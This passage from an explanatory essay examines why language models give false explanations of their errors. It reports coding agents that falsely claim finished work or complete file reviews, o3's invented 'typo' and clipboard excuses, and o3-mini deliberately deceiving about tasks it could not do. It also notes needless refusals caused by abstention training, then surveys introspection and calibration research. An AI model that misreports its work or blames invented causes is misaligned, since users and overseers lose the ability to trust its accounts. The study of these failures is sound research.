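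Every session was separate, so DeepSeek couldn't learn from its explanations, and its poor results don't show that it would have repeated the mistake after explaining it. Some sessions came closer to testing this, because the prompt reminded the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent. DeepSeek's went from 23 to 18 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The hint didn't detectably improve DeepSeek's accuracy, even though it was aimed at the same stereotype that DeepSeek could name once it knew the answer.

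When the prompt introduced the texts as coming from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent, while a neutral introduction made no difference. The community-college label must have caused some of the errors in those sessions. If Claude never mentioned the label when asked what had led it astray, its explanations were incomplete at best. Lee's word searches covered external blame, stereotyping and thanks, so they don't show whether it did, but someone could check the released transcripts.

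### Confidence that says little about the answer

The models' stated confidence was as uninformative as their explanations. Lee calculated the correlation between each model's confidence and whether its match was right. Only Claude Fable 5's was significantly positive, at 0.12. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o had negative correlations, between −0.14 and −0.27, so they tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. The other two models' correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

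GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those two, even though its average confidence in the blind sessions was only about one percentage point above its accuracy. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model, was underconfident by 27 points. DeepSeek was overconfident by 65 points and stated confidence close to 88 per cent almost regardless of the text. When Lee asked it to divide 100 per cent among the three possible writers, it gave the right one an average of 25 per cent. DeepSeek was the most confident model in the blind sessions, but Gemini's average confidence was slightly higher when the sessions with other introductions are included.

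The study used three texts on one topic in one language, so it can't show how well models judge writers' ages in general. Lee worked alone and included no human participants, who might have made the same mistakes. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody else can verify the ages. The word counts treat every mention of stereotyping alike. Lee also reports that AI tools used in the study silently altered an answer key and invented a quotation, but manual checks caught both errors.

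o3's excuses and DeepSeek's self-criticism would leave a user with opposite impressions. According to o3, its method was sound and the fault lay in typing, copying or the user's software. According to DeepSeek, its reasoning was at fault. People tend to believe an admission that makes the speaker look bad, because they assume it costs something to make. That assumption is doubtful for a model that thanks the user and criticises itself almost by routine. o3's account was false and DeepSeek's was plausible, but neither is evidence that the model had identified what went wrong.

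### Claims that can be checked against a log

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on their own, leave a record of what they did. Researchers can check an agent's account of its work against that record, which a user given a wrong Sudoku solution usually can't do.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analysed 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made in real programming sessions. Each claim was one that the agent admitted or corrected after a developer challenged it. Most of the claims (235) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one session, an agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent its changes to the wrong place.

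Only 11 of the 339 claims involved a wrong quantity, the kind of error that most resembles a typo. In one case, an agent added four files to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14. When the developer asked how the list had grown so quickly, the agent counted again and got 10. Most of the other claims would be hard to excuse as typos, because they described whole pieces of work as finished or working when they weren't.

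A further 42 claims were faulty technical explanations, and 25 of those presented an unproven cause as established. Some closely resemble excuses. One agent explained a missing completion message by claiming that the program it was using, Fractor, didn't print one during a trial run. Like o3 with its clipboard, the agent blamed the equipment, but the developer could disprove this explanation by pasting in a few lines of trial-run output that contained the message.

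The sample can't show how often agents make excuses, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent conceded. An agent that kept defending a false claim, as o3 did in the modular-arithmetic conversation, would have been left out. The researchers also took a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent of them, but that figure covers what agents say about their work before anyone objects. In the cases with an admission, the developer sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem.

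A controlled test of current models also found that agents often gave false accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had done it. The files fitted within each model's memory for a single session. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 reviews were incomplete, and in 53 per cent of those the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. In another 28 per cent it didn't mention the gap.

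Three of the models also took part in the age-matching experiment, and their results there would not have predicted this.

| | Explanations blaming something external | Incomplete file reviews | Falsely described as complete | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 96 | 53 | 39 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 52 | 40 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 114 | 59 | 34 | 3 |

In the remaining incomplete reviews, the agents neither claimed full coverage nor disclosed the gap. A model can therefore accept responsibility for a bad guess about an essay and still misreport what it did in another task. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent.

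Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates won't apply to all agent work. Their results show that 2026 models still falsely claim to have done the work, as o3 did at the start of its conversations. The researchers chose not to question the agents afterwards, so the results don't show what these models would say next if a user confronted them with a file they hadn't read.

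### Has the typo excuse become rarer?

The available counts don't settle whether these excuses have become less common. Transluce looked for invented actions and justifications in a model without a code tool, Lee looked for external blame after a guessing task, and the agent studies covered reports of work. Transluce's 352 fabricated justifications and Lee's 4 external excuses come from different tasks and were counted differently, so comparing them wouldn't show a trend. Lee's study does include two OpenAI models released about two years apart, but GPT-4o blamed something external in none of its 114 explanations and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one, so the count started at zero and could not have fallen.

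In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 23 per cent of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these corrections and objections became less frequent per user message, but a larger share of them involved misreporting.

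Misreporting's share of episodes rose while the total number of episodes fell, so misreporting may not have become more frequent. Part of the rise may also come from the greater use of command-line tools in the later data, since misreporting made up 27 per cent of episodes in those tools and 20 per cent in code editors. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either group alone. The data also exclude false reports that nobody noticed, and developers who check less as agents improve would notice fewer.

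OpenAI has tried to reduce false claims like o3's by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues note that the three GPT-5.6 models they tested came out after that change, yet claimed to have done a complete review in 48 per cent of the cases where the review was incomplete. Without o3's results on the same tasks, this figure doesn't show whether the training helped. A direct test of the typo excuse would give a current model Transluce's prompts without the code tool, and count how often it blames a typo when a user finds that its prime is divisible by 3.

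Current models still produce false external explanations. A 2026 forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a short prompt that refers to text "below" that isn't there. In reply, Claude Opus 5 writes strange passages that seem to supply the missing text. When the user asks why it wrote them, it consistently claims that they were in the user's prompt.

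## Where does the explanation of the mistake come from?

A language model explains a mistake the same way it made it, by predicting tokens from the conversation so far, which now includes the wrong answer and the user's complaint. The conversation doesn't include a record of the earlier computation, so the model can draw only on the text, its general knowledge of puzzles, people and AI, and the activations it computes as it processes its earlier answer.

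### What the model has to go on

The text rarely shows what caused an error, but models often explain it anyway. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it gave "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and offered to get the information right this time. The conversation contained no earlier answer, so Copilot had only the user's word that it had made a mistake.

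In another of their examples, a user asked a chatbot based on Meta's Llama why it couldn't link to its sources. It cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a site. When the user said these excuses made no sense, it withdrew them, gave two new reasons and added that it had no insight into the policy behind them. It later described its first reasons as guesses.

Activations could in principle provide better evidence. Later text doesn't affect them, so the activations for a grid are the same when the model explains the grid as when it wrote it, as long as the earlier text hasn't changed. In the unlucky draw from the first section, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 90 per cent, but the program drew a 3. When the user complains, the activations just before the 3 still make 4 the most likely digit. A model that could compare them with the printed digit would have grounds for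 reporting a slip. If the model had given 3 the highest probability because its method ignored columns, there would be no mismatch.

A chain of thought would be easier to consult, but some chat services remove it before the next turn. Suppose the model worked out 2143 in its chain of thought and miscopied it as 2134. Once the chain of thought is removed, only the puzzle, the wrong grid and the user's complaint remain. A model that had never found 2143 could leave exactly the same text. The model's activations and probabilities now depend only on that text, so it is equally likely to say "typo" in both cases. Transluce suggested that discarded reasoning contributed to o3's made-up claims, because users were asking about steps that were no longer in its context.

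### Why "typo" is a likely continuation

People who write "sorry, typo" to excuse a small error usually know what they meant to write, and the correct version tends to follow. A model trained on many such corrections would plausibly give "typo" a fair probability after a complaint about a few wrong digits, especially when its next task is to print a new grid. True accounts of a model's errors, such as "I filled in these digits without applying the column rule, because my network never learned it," are much rarer in its training text.

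This explanation of the word "typo" is a conjecture. To test it, one could measure the probability that a base model and its post-trained version each assign to the word after the same wrong grid and complaint. If the two probabilities were similar, the habit would come from pretraining. If the post-trained model's were much higher, post-training would have strengthened it.

Post-training could lead a model to make such excuses in two ways. It teaches the model to write as a polite assistant who takes responsibility, and this character can also acquire human failings. Magnus and colleagues quote an exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini why it had made the surgeon in a story a man, and Gemini replied that it was "a subconscious bias on my part". Post-training also rewards replies that people like. A rater can judge whether an apology is polite and its excuse plausible, but usually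 can't tell whether the excuse is true.

Chacón Sartori (2026) makes a similar argument in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true, and argues that training on human preferences favours the lovely ones. "Typo" is a lovely explanation because it is short and familiar, and it accounts for the whole error without casting doubt on the method. However, nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of training makes false excuses more common.

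Researchers have tested whether the assistant role affects what models report about themselves, but not whether it affects their excuses for mistakes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), discussed below, found that models reported interference with their activations most reliably when they answered as the assistant. When the researchers recast the same exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, the models confabulated their reports.

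### Explanations that don't match the process

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from its computation even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports which internal features contributed to the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One of the model's parallel paths estimated the sum at about 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

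Anthropic suggests the mismatch may arise because the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such a guide. This difference in how it learns would also produce false explanations of errors. In the addition example, the model misdescribed its work even though it had made no mistake and nobody had complained, so a model can do this without a motive for concealment. The evidence is limited because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and the example comes from one small model.

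The Sudoku evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had people rate the explanations that OpenAI's o1-preview gave for 20 six-by-six puzzles. The 65 per cent success rate quoted in the first section seems to refer to these puzzles, which would mean the model solved 13 of them. It solved 59 of 100 puzzles drawn at random from the full set of 2,293.

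The raters were a faculty member and two graduate students, all connected to the project. Two of them rated each explanation, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to three questions, which gave 40 ratings per question.

| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify the solution? | 2 | 21 | 17 |
| Is it detailed and easy to follow? | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Does it help the reader understand solving strategies? | 1 | 21 | 18 |

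The raters agreed moderately well, with a weighted kappa of 0.6 for the first and third questions and 0.4 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They complained that o1-preview placed digits correctly without saying why, misused basic terms and skipped around. Wrong solutions explain only some of the low ratings, because even if both "yes" ratings for justification went to solved puzzles, that would be 2 out of 26.

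These ratings measure the quality of the explanations, not whether they accurately describe how the model solved the puzzles. The researchers didn't compare the explanations with o1-preview's hidden chain of thought, so a muddled explanation could have accurately described a muddled search. The study shows that a model can solve a puzzle without being able to explain the solution well, but it doesn't show that the model's explanations misdescribed what it did.

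Other experiments do compare explanations with causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which researchers planted hints to the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their chains of thought. Chacón Sartori had models tune software and checked whether their explanations predicted the effects of their changes. In compiler optimisation, where most of what determines a program's speed is hidden from the model, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher for its actions than for its explanations. In choosing settings for machine learning, where more was visible to the model, the rate was 30 points higher for its explanations. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases. They concerned outside systems rather than the model's own errors, but the cause of a wrong digit is also largely hidden from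 the model, so the coherence of its explanation would again be a poor guide to whether the explanation is true.

Some self-explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in one dilemma about swerving to avoid pedestrians, a model's decision contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation. The successes don't carry over directly to the typo excuse, because they concern criteria that a model applies to many similar questions, whereas a typo is a one-off event that doesn't help anyone predict how the model will answer the next puzzle.

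A user can roughly check a model's explanation by regenerating it several times from the same point in the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's self-explanations can vary between runs even when the input is identical. If the explanations for the same wrong digit change from a typo to a misread clue to a skipped step, most of them must be false. If every run gives "typo", that may simply be the model's usual output. Brianne Lee similarly concluded that the explanations in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* look more like a familiar type of writing than a record of how the models reached their judgements.

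### Experiments that find some introspection

People can often tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models by requiring that a model's report depend on internal states that an outside observer couldn't infer from public evidence.

An accurate report can fail this test. In Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model wrote a sentence, reasoned about it and correctly identified its own temperature setting. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work by Song and colleagues found that such reports rely on surface cues that anyone can use. A model that rereads its wrong Sudoku solution and infers a cause is also relying on such cues, so it has no advantage over a user who reads the same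 solution.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to rule out inferences from the text by changing the activations directly. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, added it to a Claude model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, and claimed to detect one in essentially none of the control trials. If half the trials involved an injection, a "yes" would be almost conclusive, but a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

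Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to the typo excuse. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with a random word. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident. They were right that they hadn't chosen the word, but the actual cause was Lindsey's intervention.

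He then repeated the test, but injected the concept of the forced word into the activations for the sentence, before the word appeared. The model called the word an accident less often. In the printed examples, it called the word intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind, though in one it then called the reason too strange and backed away from it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the right one only after the forced word, had no similar effect. The model's judgement of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on activations from before the word. To report truthfully that a word was an unlucky draw, the model would also need to compare the word with those earlier activations.

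The experiment used random words unrelated to the sentence, which are much more conspicuous than a 3 in place of a 4. The model also needed a question that offered "accident" as an option. Lindsey stresses that these abilities usually fail, and that models may make up the details they add to a correct report.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how much such results show. They found that models couldn't reliably tell interference with their activations from unusual changes to the input, so success at detecting injected concepts may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. They also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that few introspection experiments include an independent observer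 who sees only the model's output, though this comparison is necessary to show that a model has privileged access to its own states.

A general signal that something is wrong would still be useful if the right things triggered it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on Gemma 3 27B at different stages of training. The last column assumes an injection in half the trials.

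| | Claims a concept when there is one | Claims a concept when there is none | Share of claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | 100% |
| After post-training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | about 90% |

The base model's claims were uninformative. After post-training, the model made fewer claims, but they were true. The researchers traced this to internal features that produce a "no" by default and others that turn it off when something disturbs the activations. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, and not after training to imitate example replies. Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse sharply raised its detection rate, which suggests that post-training teaches models to deny having inner states even when they could report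 something true.

If a model said "typo" as cautiously as Gemma says "yes", the word would be strong evidence of a slip. But models may say it less cautiously, because developers have a reason to discourage claims about thoughts and feelings during post-training and no comparable reason to discourage claims about typing. In Gemma, largely separate mechanisms in different layers detected a disturbance and identified it, so a model could detect that something was wrong with a digit and still only guess at the cause.

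Training may be able to connect self-reports with the processes they describe. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task that gave them certain preferences. With enough training, the models began to report these preferences accurately without being trained to. Meanwhile, the preferences shifted to earlier layers, where the components that produce verbal reports could plausibly use them. The decision and the report also relied on more similar internal components in models that reported accurately. Researchers could look for the same overlap between the computation that wrote a wrong digit and the one that wrote "typo", though a single slip is probably harder to report than a preference learned over many examples.

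*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed. It reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to have information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. But models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. With such patchy introspection, a model could correctly report that its mistake was a typo, but a user has little reason to expect it to.

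### Confabulation, lying, indifference or role-play?

Whether the excuse is a confabulation, a lie or something else depends on what happens inside the model before it writes "typo". If a researcher knows from the model's chain of thought that its wrong grid was not a slip, the four main descriptions of the excuse lead to different predictions.

| | What it says about the excuse | What would favour it |
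|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model has no access to the cause and fills the gap with a plausible story | It gives the real cause once it can read its chain of thought |
| Lying | The model represents the excuse as false and gives it anyway | Its reasoning or its activations mark the excuse as false before it replies |
| Indifference to truth | Whether the excuse is true makes no difference to whether the model gives it | It says "typo" just as often when its chain of thought, in plain view, shows another cause |
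| Role-play | The model writes what its character would say | The excuse changes with the character, while the error and the evidence stay the same |

#### Confabulation

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't directly observe how they make judgements, so they explain themselves using general beliefs about how people decide. For example, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. The case for calling the typo excuse a confabulation is that models explain themselves in much the same way. Claude's account of how it did addition was fluent, conventional and wrong, even though deception would have served no purpose.

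Later work on people offers a parallel to Lindsey's forced words. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the thing a person has chosen, and many people don't notice and go on to explain a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a study that found few systematic differences in language between explanations of real and swapped choices. It also describes a study in which false feedback influenced people more when their internal evidence was weak. A model whose chain of thought has been deleted also has weak evidence, and the user's complaint is strong feedback. According to the same paper, people can often report information involved in their thinking even when they can't report the process, so unreliable reports aren't necessarily worthless.

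Other parts of the comparison fail. People learn why people make mistakes by living among them, so their guesses about themselves are often reasonable. A model's excuses draw on the same beliefs, although it has no fingers that could slip on a keyboard. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), which deals largely with patients with brain damage, the philosopher William Hirstein describes a confabulator as someone who confidently believes an ill-grounded claim and doesn't know, but should know, that it is ill-grounded. It is unclear whether a model believes its excuse, or in what sense it should know better. The definition used here requires only a false account, given without intent to deceive and without access to the true cause. It avoids the question of belief, but intent to deceive must still be ruled out.

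#### Lying

Anthropic's research on lie detection treats a model as dishonest when it generates statements it believes to be false. The best argument for calling the typo excuse a lie is that models have the relevant knowledge. The forum post *Why is o1 so deceptive* makes this argument about OpenAI's o1 model, which supplied fake references when a user asked for references. The author argues that o1 knew the user wanted real ones, in the sense that it would say so if asked. By the same standard, most current models know that they don't type, because they would say so in a new conversation.

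That standard may be too generous, because information a model produces in answer to one question may play no part in its answer to another. Researchers also disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. Magnus and colleagues quote Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne's view that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states that are "at least somewhat belief-like", but are more doubtful.

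Better evidence would show that the model represented the excuse as false when it gave it. Halstead and Westover looked for this in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by asking it to do things it couldn't, such as carrying out a long program exactly as written. They note that when an ordinary model falsely claims success, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please or deliberate deception, but that o3-mini's chain of thought frequently revealed intentional deception. For a typo excuse, the equivalent would be a chain of thought in which the model recognizes that its method is broken and then plans to call the error a slip. A signal in the activations like the one Kumaran and colleagues found for wrong answers might also help, if researchers could show that it also marks false excuses. The absence of such a plan from the chain of thought wouldn't rule out deception,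 since chains of thought can leave out real influences on what a model says.

#### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it. In its 2025 study, Anthropic applied the term to Claude 3.5 Haiku when the model had to find the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. GPT-4's story about the unsquared term could have arisen in the same way, since Kohane had already supplied the correct coefficient and GPT-4 only had to explain how to reach it.

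Magnus and colleagues conclude that "Chatbot apologies are bullshit," in Frankfurt's sense of the word. They argue that chatbots echo what people say and lack the linguistic and moral agency that an apology requires. They allow that a chatbot's apologies could be informative if it apologised more for serious errors than for minor ones and refused to apologise when it had made none. Excuses could become informative in the same way if the word "typo" appeared mostly after real slips.

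Indifference has one advantage over the other labels, because it also covers excuses that happen to be true. If a model would say "typo" whatever had gone wrong, its excuse is no better founded when it really did miscopy a digit. Lindsey would call such a report accurate but ungrounded, because it wouldn't have changed if the internal state had been different. The main objection is that models can't always be indifferent, because some of their self-reports do depend on their internal states. Another objection is that Frankfurt's bullshitter has something to gain, and it isn't obvious that a model does. A more modest version of the claim is that the indifference lies in training, because the reward for an excuse can't depend on its truth if raters can't check it.

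#### Role-play

Lindsey describes the assistant as a character whose lines the model produces. If so, "typo" may simply be what the character would say. This explains details that the other labels don't, such as why o3 mentioned a clipboard and Gemini claimed a subconscious. People in the training text have keyboards, clipboards and subconscious minds, so a character based on those people would have them too.

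However, a theatre audience knows that an actor's false statements are part of a play, while a user who asks why a Sudoku solution is wrong has not agreed to a fiction. Magnus and colleagues discuss Fintan Mallory's proposal that users engage in make-believe when they treat a chatbot's output as assertions. They accept for the sake of argument that this can work for claims about the world, because the pretence helps users learn about something outside it. It fails for apologies, which concern only the imagined speaker. A typo excuse has the form of an assertion, but it is also about the speaker, so playing along doesn't help the user learn anything about the grid.

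The experiments with Alice and Bob show that the role a model plays can affect how accurate its self-reports are. Models gave their most reliable reports as the assistant, which is evidence against treating the assistant as just another role.

Role-play is compatible with the other three labels because it describes where the words come from, while the others describe what the model has access to and what controls its answer. Confabulation is the best-supported label for a false typo claim about a grid whose chain of thought is gone, because the model no longer had access to evidence of the real cause. It fits o3's claims about a code interpreter less well, because o3 could have avoided them without any record of its earlier reasoning. Nothing in the conversation had given it a tool for running code.

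## Which training brings stated confidence into line with accuracy?

If a model says it is only 40 per cent sure of a Sudoku grid, the user is prepared for a wrong one, and the model has little need to excuse the error later. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to add such a warning. Researchers have tried three changes to the reward. One deducts points for wrong answers, so that the model learns to abstain when it is unsure. Another scores the model on both its answer and a numerical statement of its confidence. The third rewards the model for reporting how much its repeated attempts disagree, which is different from how likely it is to be right.

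### Deducting points for wrong answers

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose depends on a confidence threshold t, which the question states. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6.

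At this threshold, the guesser from the earlier example, with 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones, drops from 73 points to 73 − 81 = −8. The model that abstained when unsure still scores 70. A model that ignores the column rule and picks among the eight possible grids of the small Sudoku would lose an average of 2.5 points per puzzle, so it should abstain.

The rule is a proposal for benchmarks and doesn't describe how OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, trains its models. Other groups, however, have used similar rules as training rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a fixed confidence threshold of 50 per cent.

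TruthRL uses GRPO, which makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the average for its group. If only correct answers earn a reward, an abstention becomes less likely whenever another answer in its group is right. Subtracting a point for each error can reverse this. In a group of one right answer, eight wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is then −0.7, so the abstention, which scores 0, becomes more likely.

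The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets when the model was given retrieved documents.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
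| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

TruthRL produced about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than training on correctness alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on how heavily the user penalizes errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, TruthRL would score 44.4 − 56.4 = −12, so a user who weighs errors this way would be better off with a model that never answered.

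Abstention training can also lead to needless refusals. In an older method called R-Tuning, researchers relabel the questions that a model never answers correctly as "I don't know" and train the model on the new labels. Wei and colleagues identified these questions by sampling 256 answers to each question. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer from memory, R-Tuning cut its wrong answers from 61.4 to 11.3 per cent but also cut its right answers from 22.7 to 9.8 per cent. TruthRL cut wrong answers almost as much, to 12.9 per cent, but lowered right answers only to 18.6 per cent.

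### One model for every threshold

A user with a newspaper puzzle can tolerate more errors than one checking a drug dose, so a model would ideally adjust to the threshold t set in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this directly. They drew a new t at random for each mathematics problem, stated the rule in the prompt, and rewarded the model accordingly. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with t. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

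*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average score, the standard version divides by the standard deviation, which gives every group the same spread of scores. Suppose a group has four abstentions and six wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer loses 1 point, and the abstentions are 0.6 points above average. At 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, and the abstentions are 5.4 points above average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both figures into 1.22, so the training signal is identical. The threshold can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

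He and colleagues therefore removed the division. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. They gradually scaled down the scores for high thresholds until, by the end of training, a right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t. When t is 0.75, a right answer earns 0.25 points and a wrong one loses 0.75. The loss is still three times the gain, so the break-even point doesn't change.

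Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions increased from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the share of given answers that were right rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target at the strictest setting. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, which supports their diagnosis. When the model had to answer everything, its accuracy across eight benchmarks was 57.4 per cent, against 58.2 per cent after ordinary training, so learning to abstain reduced its ability only slightly.

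The benefit was largest where a model could work out the answer. In a 30-billion-parameter version, accuracy on competition mathematics fell short of the requested level by an average of 22 points after ordinary training and zero after the new method. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the average shortfall was about 37 points after either kind of training. Sudoku is closer to the mathematics problems, but neither the training data nor the benchmarks cover it directly.

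A model that abstains on a Sudoku it can't solve has no wrong answer to excuse. The penalty could also improve the model's reply when a user complains. In the earlier example, the user's estimate that a fresh attempt would be right fell to about 41 per cent after one wrong grid. A model with the same estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent for answering should decline to offer a second grid.

But these methods score a single reply to a single question. If the model still gives a wrong grid, its reward is settled before anyone complains, so it faces no penalty for calling the error a typo. A developer could extend the rule to explanations, so that "typo" would have a positive expected score only when it was more than 75 per cent likely to be true, and "I don't know what went wrong" would score 0. The developer would need to know the real cause of each error, which ordinary question sets don't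 record.

### Rewarding an honest number

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

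p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the model gets its best average score by honestly stating q = p, because its choice of q can't change p and matching them makes the squared gap zero. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average. Stating 0.95 scores 0.36 − 0.35² = 0.2375, and stating 1 scores 0.20. Understating confidence is penalised in the same way, so stating 0.25 also scores 0.2375.

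An honest model receives an average reward of p², which increases with p, so the reward also favors finding the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would remove this incentive, because a model could get a perfect score by writing a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared term alone, its accuracy fell to zero in this way.

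A logarithmic penalty, like the squared one, is lowest when the stated confidence is honest, but it can outweigh the point for a right answer. At p = 0.6, an honest answer would score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. In a toy guessing task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty stopped making real guesses, while one trained with the squared penalty got 34.4 per cent right. This collapse does not always happen, since on ordinary questions the logarithmic penalty did only slightly worse than the squared one.

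The calibration reward can be derived from the threshold rule. In the scaled-down version of that rule, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever q is at least t, the total over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these totals gives exactly the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues derived the same reward by averaging over thresholds, after their attempt to train on one random threshold at a time had failed. When a model states calibrated confidence, the user can choose a threshold and ignore any answer whose confidence is below it.

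### How far the calibration transfers

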